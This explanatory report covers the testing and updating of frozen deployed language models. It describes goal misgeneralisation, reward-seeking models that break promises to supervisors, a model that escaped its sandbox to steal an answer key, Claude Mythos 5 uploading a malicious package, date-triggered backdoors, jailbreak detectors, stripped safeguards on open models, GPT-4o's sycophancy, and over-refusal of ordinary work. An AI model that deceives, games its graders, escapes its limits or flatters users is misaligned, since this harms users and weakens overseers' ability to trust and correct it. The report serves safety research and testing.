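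Chatbots, like clinical prediction models, need to be tested on more than one kind of performance. A chatbot might still identify which of two patients is in more danger, yet send too few people to a doctor because its users are now older and sicker than those in its tests. Davis and colleagues also recommend updating models when their performance declines rapidly, and not only at fixed intervals of six months or a year. Similarly, it is sensible to retest a chatbot when a new group starts using it, and not only on a schedule. The clinical findings apply much more directly if a deployer uses a language model to produce risk scores.

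### Signs in everyday use

Deployers can spot trouble early by tracking complaints per conversation for each group of users. Total complaints can stay flat while those from Spanish speakers or older users rise. But people complain only about faults they notice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. Some of that information may still be wrong. According to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026), about a third of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, partly because of trouble affording or getting care. People who have trouble getting care may have no doctor to catch a mistake.

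Refusals can reveal a new task that the model handles poorly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work uses of ChatGPT. A model tested mainly on patients' questions might refuse to summarise a nurse's notes about an overdose. It might also be too compliant and invent a missing dose instead of asking for it. The nurse would probably report the refusal but might never notice the invented dose, so testers have to deliberately look for excessive compliance.

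If the refusal rate changes while the weights, instructions and filters stay the same, the requests must have changed. The deployer should check which tasks account for the difference. More refusals could also mean that more people are trying to misuse the model, and the deployer should test for that separately.

### What privacy hides

Developers often cannot read the conversations that would show how a group is faring. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, the researchers did not read users' messages and used software to sort them into categories. Such software can count health questions, but the counts don't show whether the answers were good. A classifier could also score the answers, but it might miss the same things the model misses, especially if the two are similar models.

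Small groups of users are the hardest to detect. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, researchers who linked ChatGPT messages to outside data, such as users' occupations, could report results only for groups of at least 100 users. This limit protects users' identities, but it can hide a new group while it is small. OpenAI's adoption figures exclude users under 18, and OpenAI relies on users to report their ages and guesses their gender from their first names. A developer may therefore miss a rise in use by children, or by adults in a crisis who have told it nothing about themselves.

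Some people will share their conversations if asked. The Rutgers project recruited 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to let researchers study their ChatGPT conversations for a year. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people with the most sensitive problems may be the least willing to take part. A deployer can partly make up for this by paying people from a growing group of users to write realistic requests and asking professionals who work with that group to judge the answers.

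## Checking whether its goals hold in new conditions

A model may behave well throughout training for a reason that stops holding later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to organise Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same bookings. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant urges her to go to the restaurant anyway and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

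This fault existed before the pandemic exposed it. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation because the training feedback was correct and the assistant competently does something else even though it could still do the intended task. "Goal" here means only a task that the model's behaviour reliably achieves, whether or not the model wants anything.

This failure is worse than ordinary confusion because the agent is still competent. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new guide and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

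### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment in these steps:

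1. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.
2. They tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.
3. They trained more agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin's place was random. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

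While the coin was at the end of every level, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the agent apparently learned "go right" because it was easier. Once 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. That loss was enough to change what the agents learned, although a developer watching average scores might hardly have noticed it.

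The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin rather than just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels. A program that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. A tester therefore needs to know how often a model with the wrong goal would pass by luck.

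The experiment shows that correct feedback can teach the wrong goal. But these agents were small networks that had learned only one game, and language models are trained on text about a much wider range of situations, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in chatbots.

### Evidence from language models

Shah and colleagues found a harmless case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They prompted it with ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known, but every example had involved asking a question first. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun. The right answer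 to every multiple-choice question in training was option A, and the model learned to choose that position instead of working out the answer.

A more worrying possibility is that models learn to seek the approval of whatever grades them. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished these two aims in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.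 Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These versions came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the o3 that the public used. But the growing gap suggests that more reinforcement learning can strengthen this dependence.

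In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a stronger example by training a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. It never made such attacks before this training. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. This shows that a model can pass ordinary alignment tests while having a goal that leads to serious harm in other situations. It is not a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, because the training feedback wrongly rewarded cheating.

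Learning to cheat does not always have such broad effects. The model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat, but it showed little other misbehaviour. The harm probably depends on the model, the tasks and the length of training, and nobody can yet predict it reliably.

### When the date is what changes

The date is one condition that is certain to change for a frozen model. Everything in its training happened before some date, and a growing share of its use comes after it. If training ended in 2025, the rules "behave well" and "behave well until 2026" would earn the same reward, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did.

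A model could follow the second rule only if it had some way to tell the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found two separate signs that models have one. If a text begins "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", but if the year is late enough, it will switch to "is" or "will". Across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the switch came within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average. Models that have learned to follow instructions can also state a year when asked what year it is.

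A model that states the year correctly may still use verb tenses that fit its training period. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt of a small model trained to use such prompts, it stated that year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the new year only 1.7% of the time. Among the other models they tried, tenses shifted to the new year in at most 53% of cases.

A model's bad behaviour could depend on the date, though knowing the date is harmless in itself. Researchers have planted such behaviour in models, which shows that it is possible. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, in which planted bad behaviour survived later reinforcement learning because the training prompts never included its trigger.

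Their own experiment tests whether regular updates would help. They labelled school science questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and taught a small model a mixture of three rules, each with a different cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026). Each rule was to answer questions labelled up to its cutoff and refuse later ones. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, and then to those labelled 2026.

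| Stage | Most common rule | Share of responses following it | Correct on questions labelled 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rules were planted | Answer up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answer up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answer up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each update corrected the model's behaviour for the year it covered but not for the following year. The zeros in the last column are less surprising given that none of the three planted rules allowed an answer in 2027. If the mixture had included a rule to answer in every year, training might have favoured that rule. The experiment shows that a model can do well after each update and still fail the following year, but it provides no evidence that real models contain such rules.

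Date-dependent behaviour can also arise without any example of it in the training data. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the kindly goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier robot. It had evidently combined the fine-tuning with what it had learned about the films in earlier training. Here too the researchers chose the data to produce the effect. None of these experiments found an ordinary commercial model becoming less aligned because its training period had passed.

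### Would learning during use correct a wrong goal?

The usual account of learned goals is based on the assumption that training ends completely before the model is used. The model earns its rewards in training, and then its wrong goal becomes apparent during use, when nothing can correct it. If the model kept learning, bad results could change the goal, so freezing it might seem to be part of the problem.

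The distinction between a frozen model and one that is still learning matters less than it may seem, because either can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions. After a thousand learning steps, a model's next action depends on what it has learned so far, just as it would if the model had been frozen and released at that point. The next situation may be the first in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different actions. Learning from a mistake can change what the model does later, but only after the first mistake has happened.

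Shah and colleagues show this with an agent that never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In another version, trees could not grow back once they were all gone. The agent still cut them all down, and no later learning could bring them back.

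Learning during use would probably correct some wrong goals and entrench others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, gives reasons to expect both. When a model misbehaves in a new situation, developers could quickly retrain it to handle that situation properly, which might work better than rewriting its instructions. But they would lose control over what it learns from. A model rewarded for sales could become more manipulative, much as a salesperson might, and if copies of the model shared a memory, a bad goal could spread between them.

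Correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* points out that developers tend to fix misalignment they can see, so only hidden misalignment would last. It adds that hidden misalignment is a rather specific condition, so it is not obvious why a model would drift into it. Højmark and colleagues give one possible reason. A model that aims at the grader's approval and correctly guesses what the grader wants will get high reward, so further training will not penalise it. If it guesses wrong, training may improve its guesses without changing its aim.

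Freezing a model's weights stops it from acquiring a worse goal during use, but also stops it from correcting itself. Freezing therefore suits a developer who is good at finding the conditions in which a model goes wrong. Continued learning is better suited to tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm.

### Tests a developer can run

To look for a wrong goal, a tester has to create the equivalent of a level with the coin moved:

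1. List what stayed the same throughout training and release testing. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and cheap clean water in rich countries. For an agent, the list might include tools that always worked and tasks that always had a solution.
2. For each item, name a simpler goal that would have produced the same good behaviour.
3. Write cases in which the simpler goal and the intended one call for different actions.
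4. Where the model fails, run the case again with the right action spelled out in the instructions. If it then succeeds, it had the ability and was doing something else. If it still fails, it may just be incompetent.

Suppose an AI travel agent has always worked in a market where the cheapest ticket was also a sensible one. It may have learned the simpler goal of finding the lowest price, rather than the goal of finding a sensible ticket. A tester could create a scenario in which the cheapest route goes through a region whose airports are about to close, and see which ticket the model buys.

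Writing "the year is 2029" in the prompt is a weak way to simulate a later date, because it may change the year the model states but leave other signs of the date unchanged. The tester should also change the news, file dates and software versions that the model sees, and run the same tasks with dates from the training period for comparison. A developer who keeps the exact snapshot can later run a better test, using real material from a year after release. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest leaving unnecessary dates out of prompts so that the model's behaviour depends less on them. This conflicts with the need to tell a model the date so that it will check old facts. An operator who supplies the date should test the system with it included.

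**Altered environments.** Testers can change one feature of the environment at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. Developers can also train the model in these altered environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports less goal misgeneralisation when training concentrates on situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, since a simpler goal and the true one tend to lead to different behaviour there.

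**Varied incentives.** The tester changes what the model has reason to think will earn approval, then checks whether its behaviour changes to match. The easiest way to do this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could treat such a prompt as a test and choose the answer that looked aligned. They changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead. Most deployers cannot fine-tune a commercial model in this way, and the fine-tuned copy has different weights from the deployed model.

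### Why a pass is weak evidence

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated. But when the investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

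Anthropic had tested these models extensively before release and saw no warning of misbehaviour this severe, but it had never given them an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so they are not a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. But they show that one unplanned condition can reveal behaviour that a large set of tests missed. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

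More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Let q be the share of future requests that involve a condition nobody tested, e the failure rate on familiar requests and f the failure rate under the new condition. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − q) × e + q × f

If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen familiar cases without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on familiar cases is below 0.1%. The test doesn't show how often the model fails on unfamiliar cases. If 5% of the cases it encounters in use are unfamiliar, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, and testing another 3,000 familiar cases would barely narrow that range.

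New kinds of test do reduce this uncertainty, because each one covers a condition that was previously untested. But as Shah and colleagues point out, developers often fail to include the relevant variety even for image classifiers, and far more conditions have stayed constant throughout a model's training. A deployer should therefore not rely only on passing the tests when the system can take irreversible actions. The system can hand the decision to a person whenever the situation differs from those in the tests, but it will then interrupt people often, and it may not recognise every new situation as new.

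## Checking whether its safeguards still stop misuse

Unlike ordinary users, attackers change their requests based on how the model responds. They try things until something gets past its safeguards, and then they keep using it. A frozen model makes this easier, because an attack that works today will probably work next month, and whoever finds it can share it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The most useful jailbreaks for attackers are universal, meaning the same text works with almost any harmful request. In 2023, the website JailbreakChat let people post universal jailbreaks and vote on them. It listed the most popular first, so a newcomer with no skill could copy the one at the top.

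### How fast a fixed detector falls behind

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a detector, a filter that decides whether to block each prompt. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from online forums. The other 3,000 were based on 76 prompts from JailbreakChat. For each day, they drew ten of the 76 at random, favouring either prompts with many votes, as a novice might, or prompts gaining votes quickly, as an experienced user might.

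A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole test it missed about 4%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When the researchers retrained it every week, treating its own verdicts as correct, it missed only 0.3%. Having people label every new prompt did no better. (The false-alarm rate has to be very low because most requests are harmless. A service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them at 0.1%.)

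Retraining a detector on its own predictions works only if the detector is good enough to begin with. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a looser false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Weekly retraining | People labelled the first month | People labelled only the first week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| On people's labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| On the detector's own verdicts | 0.2% | 2.5% |

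When the detector had only a week of labelled data, retraining it on its own verdicts made it slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. It also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were missing from the data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A second method caught 51% and 79%. After the model gives a harmful answer, this method swaps ten other harmful questions into the prompt and counts how many kinds of harm result. It can reveal a new jailbreak to analysts, but only after the model has answered.

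The study probably understates how quickly a detector fails against determined attackers, because it assumes they do not adapt to it. It also covers only single prompts written by people in 2023. The language model stayed fixed throughout, so the figures measure how the detector aged. A jailbreak that gets past a detector may still fail if the model refuses.

Another difficulty is that developers were updating their chatbots in 2023, so attackers had to replace prompts that no longer worked. Against a frozen model, attackers would have less reason to write new prompts, so their prompts might change more slowly than in this dataset. But the most effective old prompts would keep working unless the operator blocked them without updating the model.

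Network security has a longer record of the same problem. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malicious software generates automatically. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed many of the addresses that appeared in later years. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got worse within a year or two, so retraining once did not help for long.

### What one company's filter missed

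*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that the security company Sangfor put into commercial use on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, the company had to retrain it for 15 new kinds of misuse.

The paper gives results for six of them: three new ways of disguising a forbidden request and three kinds of harmful content that the filter had not learned to recognise. It uses the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 100. The original filter scored between 22 and 84. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, and it blocked 67% of harmless requests that resembled one of the new disguises.

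After six rounds of retraining, the filter scored at least 96 on all six. Its scores on six standard safety tests changed by at most about 3 points, so an operator who watched only those tests would have seen no sign of the original filter's weaknesses.

The low starting scores are to be expected because Sangfor chose cases the filter had already failed on, so they don't show what share of all misuse it missed. Some of the change was also in the rules, since one of the new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which only some governments would count as misuse.

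Each new version of the filter took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work to confirm the threat and prepare examples. Ming and colleagues keep the human check partly because attackers could otherwise corrupt the filter by feeding it misleading examples. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor. These times are for a small separate filter, which is much quicker to retrain than a large language model.

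### When the words for abuse change

A safeguard can also become less effective when nobody is trying to defeat it, because abusive language changes. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham and is now also a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models recognised hate speech in Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o did best on average, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 (out of 1) for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022.

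Much of that fall may come from a change in the sample. This score drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model is as good as before, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. One small model caught no hateful posts in any year, but its score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which suggests that hateful posts shrank from about half of the sample to under a third. If so, a model with GPT-4o's 2017 error rates would have scored about 0.64 in 2022. GPT-4o's training data also runs to October 2023, later than all the posts, so the fall is not evidence of ageing after release.

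The study is more useful as a warning that fixed tests may not predict how well models handle changing language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models on four established hate-speech tests and compared each ranking with the one from the yearly posts. The correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a second experiment, they replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word or a new use of an old one, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the change. The fixed tests did not reliably predict performance in this experiment either, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.19.

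All of these estimates are so uncertain that there may be no relation, so the study does not show that models with high scores on fixed tests do worse on changing language. But it also gives a deployer no reason to take a high score as a sign that a model will handle changing language well. Running several fixed tests might not help, because their scores correlated somewhat more strongly with one another (0.36 on average) than with performance on changing language.

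### Testing with current attacks

To check whether safeguards have become less effective as the world changed, testers need attacks that have become public since release and requests that use current slang, because rerunning the attacks from the release tests shows only whether the system itself has changed. They also need harmless requests that look like the new attacks, to see whether the safeguards block too much. Running every test with and without any separate filter shows which part of the system is stopping the misuse.

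The average success rate can be misleading. Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks, and 299 always fail while one always works. The average is only 0.3%, but attackers will soon all use the one that works.

The tester should also measure how much easier the model's weaknesses have become to find. One way is to give a skilled team the same budget every few months, let it use anything public, and record how long it takes to get a seriously harmful answer. If this took three weeks at release and now takes an afternoon, the safeguards have become less effective, whatever the original test shows. The team needs to be about equally skilled each time, because a better team could get a harmful answer faster even if the safeguards worked as well as before.

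### A proof that no fixed set of guardrails is complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of the prompts. He treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement about forbidden prompts only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. His main theorem is that for every such checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The proof has five steps:

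1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, adding some harmless words to it would make a longer one that the policy still forbids.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
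3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
4. This program can be short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. (A million takes 20 bits.) If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
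5. The program would then output a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any guardrails, but this does not follow from the theorem alone. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. A filter that refused every request would stop every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for guardrails that let useful requests through. Better support than the proof comes from a large public competition, cited by Vassilev, in which attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate.

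Real systems accept prompts of limited length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case, but the simpler, practical obstacle is that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

Even if some prompt always gets through, the theorem does not show how long attackers will take to find it or how much harm it will do. The theorem applies equally to guardrails that fail within an hour and to guardrails that fail only after a year of expert work. It also applies to guardrails that the operator updates every day, so it cannot show that updating them is better than freezing them.

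NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, presented the proof in June 2026 as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. It recommends employing people to look for new attacks before criminals find them, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Each update helps because it can make attackers' existing prompts useless, even though others remain to be found.

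### Models that nobody can recall

This advice assumes that somebody controls the system, but nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

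When a developer publishes a safer version of an open model, users have to choose to install it, and many keep using old ones. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines. Some models, including Llama 3, appeared on 360 of 362 days, although a typical server address was visible on only five days. Old versions of Ollama also stayed in use long after newer ones came out.

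Companies that pay others to host open models also keep using old versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests that it is convenient for customers to keep a version that has already passed their tests. This is sensible for the customer, but newer safeguards reach users slowly as a result.

People who want to misuse an open model can switch off any separate filter and train the model further until it stops refusing, which is easier than looking for jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already have their safeguards disabled in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can do this and publish the result for everyone else. The safeguards on an open model may therefore do little to stop a skilled attacker even on release day, and over time more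 unskilled people gain access to altered copies.

Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because a user cannot bring back knowledge that the model never had. Several studies have found that this makes models considerably harder to retrain for harm, but one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Tse and colleagues add that a user can still give the model the missing information in documents. They also recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer of GLM-5.3 first gave selected security partners access to the model, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights last. Until then, the developer could still correct anything that went wrong.

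### Whether old models become more dangerous

Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that old models become easier to misuse because later safety improvements do not reach them. He noticed how easily old models could be jailbroken, and expects Claude Fable 5.2 to be trivial to jailbreak by 2035. Some of its capabilities, particularly in biology, would still be just as deadly. Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5.2 or put new filters in front of it, but Mcmurchie says an open model of similar ability would raise the same problem. He gives no measurements, and describes his list of possible disasters as guesswork.

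One reply is that society's defences also improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways to respond once a dangerous ability has spread: discouraging harmful use, blocking or reducing the harm, and repairing the damage. Against cyberattacks, for example, prosecution deters criminals, software updates block known methods, and backups limit the losses. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give their developers time to warn others and prepare. But this point concerns AI systems seizing power, and the essay presents human misuse as more troubling.

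How well this reply works depends on the kind of harm. A model's skill at breaking into the software of 2026 becomes less useful as people replace that software, though it may still work against neglected systems. Human bodies can't be updated the way software can, and six months is probably too short to build new defences against a disease. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, but they will do so only if governments require it or they choose to.

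Another reply is that an old model adds less danger as better ones spread. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each open model with what people can already get elsewhere, since a model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and widely available. This is a good reason not to worry much about a weak model from 2023, but it holds only if the better models are at least as easy to misuse. If newer open models lack dangerous knowledge and newer closed ones have strong safeguards, an old unprotected model could remain the best tool an attacker can get.

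An old model may also add little risk only because newer models have become more dangerous. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each increase looks acceptable by itself.

Much of this debate doesn't apply to a company that runs an old open model on its own servers, because the company can restrict who uses its copy, install a new filter or switch the model off. Switching it off protects the company's own users but doesn't affect the copies that other people have.

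## Testing what a new version may break

A stale fact, a weakened filter or a new group of users can each give a deployer reason to replace a frozen model. The replacement may fix the old fault and have new ones. A discrete update gives the deployer a chance to find them before most users meet the new version:

1. Rerun the old version's tests on the new one, with the same prompts and settings. First correct any out-of-date answers in the marking scheme.
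2. Add tests for whatever the update should change. Some of them should look quite unlike the examples in the new training data.
3. Give both versions the same recent requests and compare their answers one by one.
4. Release the new version to a few users first.
5. Keep the old version ready to switch back on.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two versions can have the same score and fail on different requests. Suppose each handles 900 of 1,000 requests well. Both might fail on the same 100, or the new version might have fixed 60 faults and introduced 60 regressions. Let b be the number of requests that only the old version handled well, and c the number that only the new version handled well. The usual check for an overall difference is

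z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the versions were equally good, z would rarely be above 2. With b = 50 and c = 30, z is about 2.2, so the new version is probably worse. If b and c are both 60, z is 0, but the tester still has to read 60 regressions and weigh them by severity.

Some differences between versions' answers arise by chance. When Chen and colleagues compared the 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models, they also asked a single version the same questions twice. Kaplan notes that its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Kaplan also notes that none of the version comparisons in a short review states the smallest change its method could detect. A tester should therefore run the old version twice before trying the new one. If the old version's two runs differ on 5% of requests, and the old and new versions differ on 6%, the update has probably changed very little.

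A trial release to a few users catches common faults but misses rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The trial would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and somebody would still have to notice the fault.

### What earlier comparisons found

Updates usually bring both gains and losses. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts, but it made more formatting mistakes in code and became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Chen and colleagues trace part of its drop in accuracy on prime-number questions to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to, so a prompt that suited the old version no longer worked as well. Deployers should expect to revise their instructions for each new version.

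*The Moving Target* audits three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of trustworthiness. Across 36,000 marked answers, the average change from one generation to the next was well above what chance would produce. That average counts improvements and declines alike, so the models did not necessarily become less trustworthy, but a safety score for one generation is poor evidence about its successor.

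Political answers can shift too. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks with 200 questions on 12 political topics. The questions came from real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts were larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with new versions.

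That timing suggests that updates caused much of the movement, but not which part of an update was responsible. A new version may have learned about recent regulations, so some of the shift could reflect better knowledge rather than a change in political leaning. A deployer that promises neutral answers should care about any consistent lean, while one that follows current law might welcome some of the changes.

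*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected chatbots' scores of presidential actions every day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For most models, scores from days 25 apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more, on average, than scores from consecutive days. For Mistral's model, the average difference rose from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0 for days 25 apart, mostly because of one change to the company's system in the middle of the month. That 25-day difference was larger than the same-day differences between several of the other models and their rivals. A monthly average would have made the change look gradual.

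Sudden changes in a model's answers can also be misleading, because the test itself may have changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found abrupt, lasting shifts in the answers of models without internet access on three dates that autumn. Model updates could explain these shifts, but the one on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies may have updated their models on the same day, or the study's set-up may have changed. A tester can distinguish between these explanations by running an open model from an unchanged file alongside the commercial ones. If the open model's answers also shift, the cause is in the tester's own software or prompts.

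### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was partly meant to keep the model current. OpenAI first described the aim, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as making the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined changes including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

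Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new reward based on these ratings probably made the problem worse. The updated model praised people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

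OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways before the full release, and none of them stopped it:

- **Fixed tests.** The results were generally good, but no test used to approve releases measured flattery.
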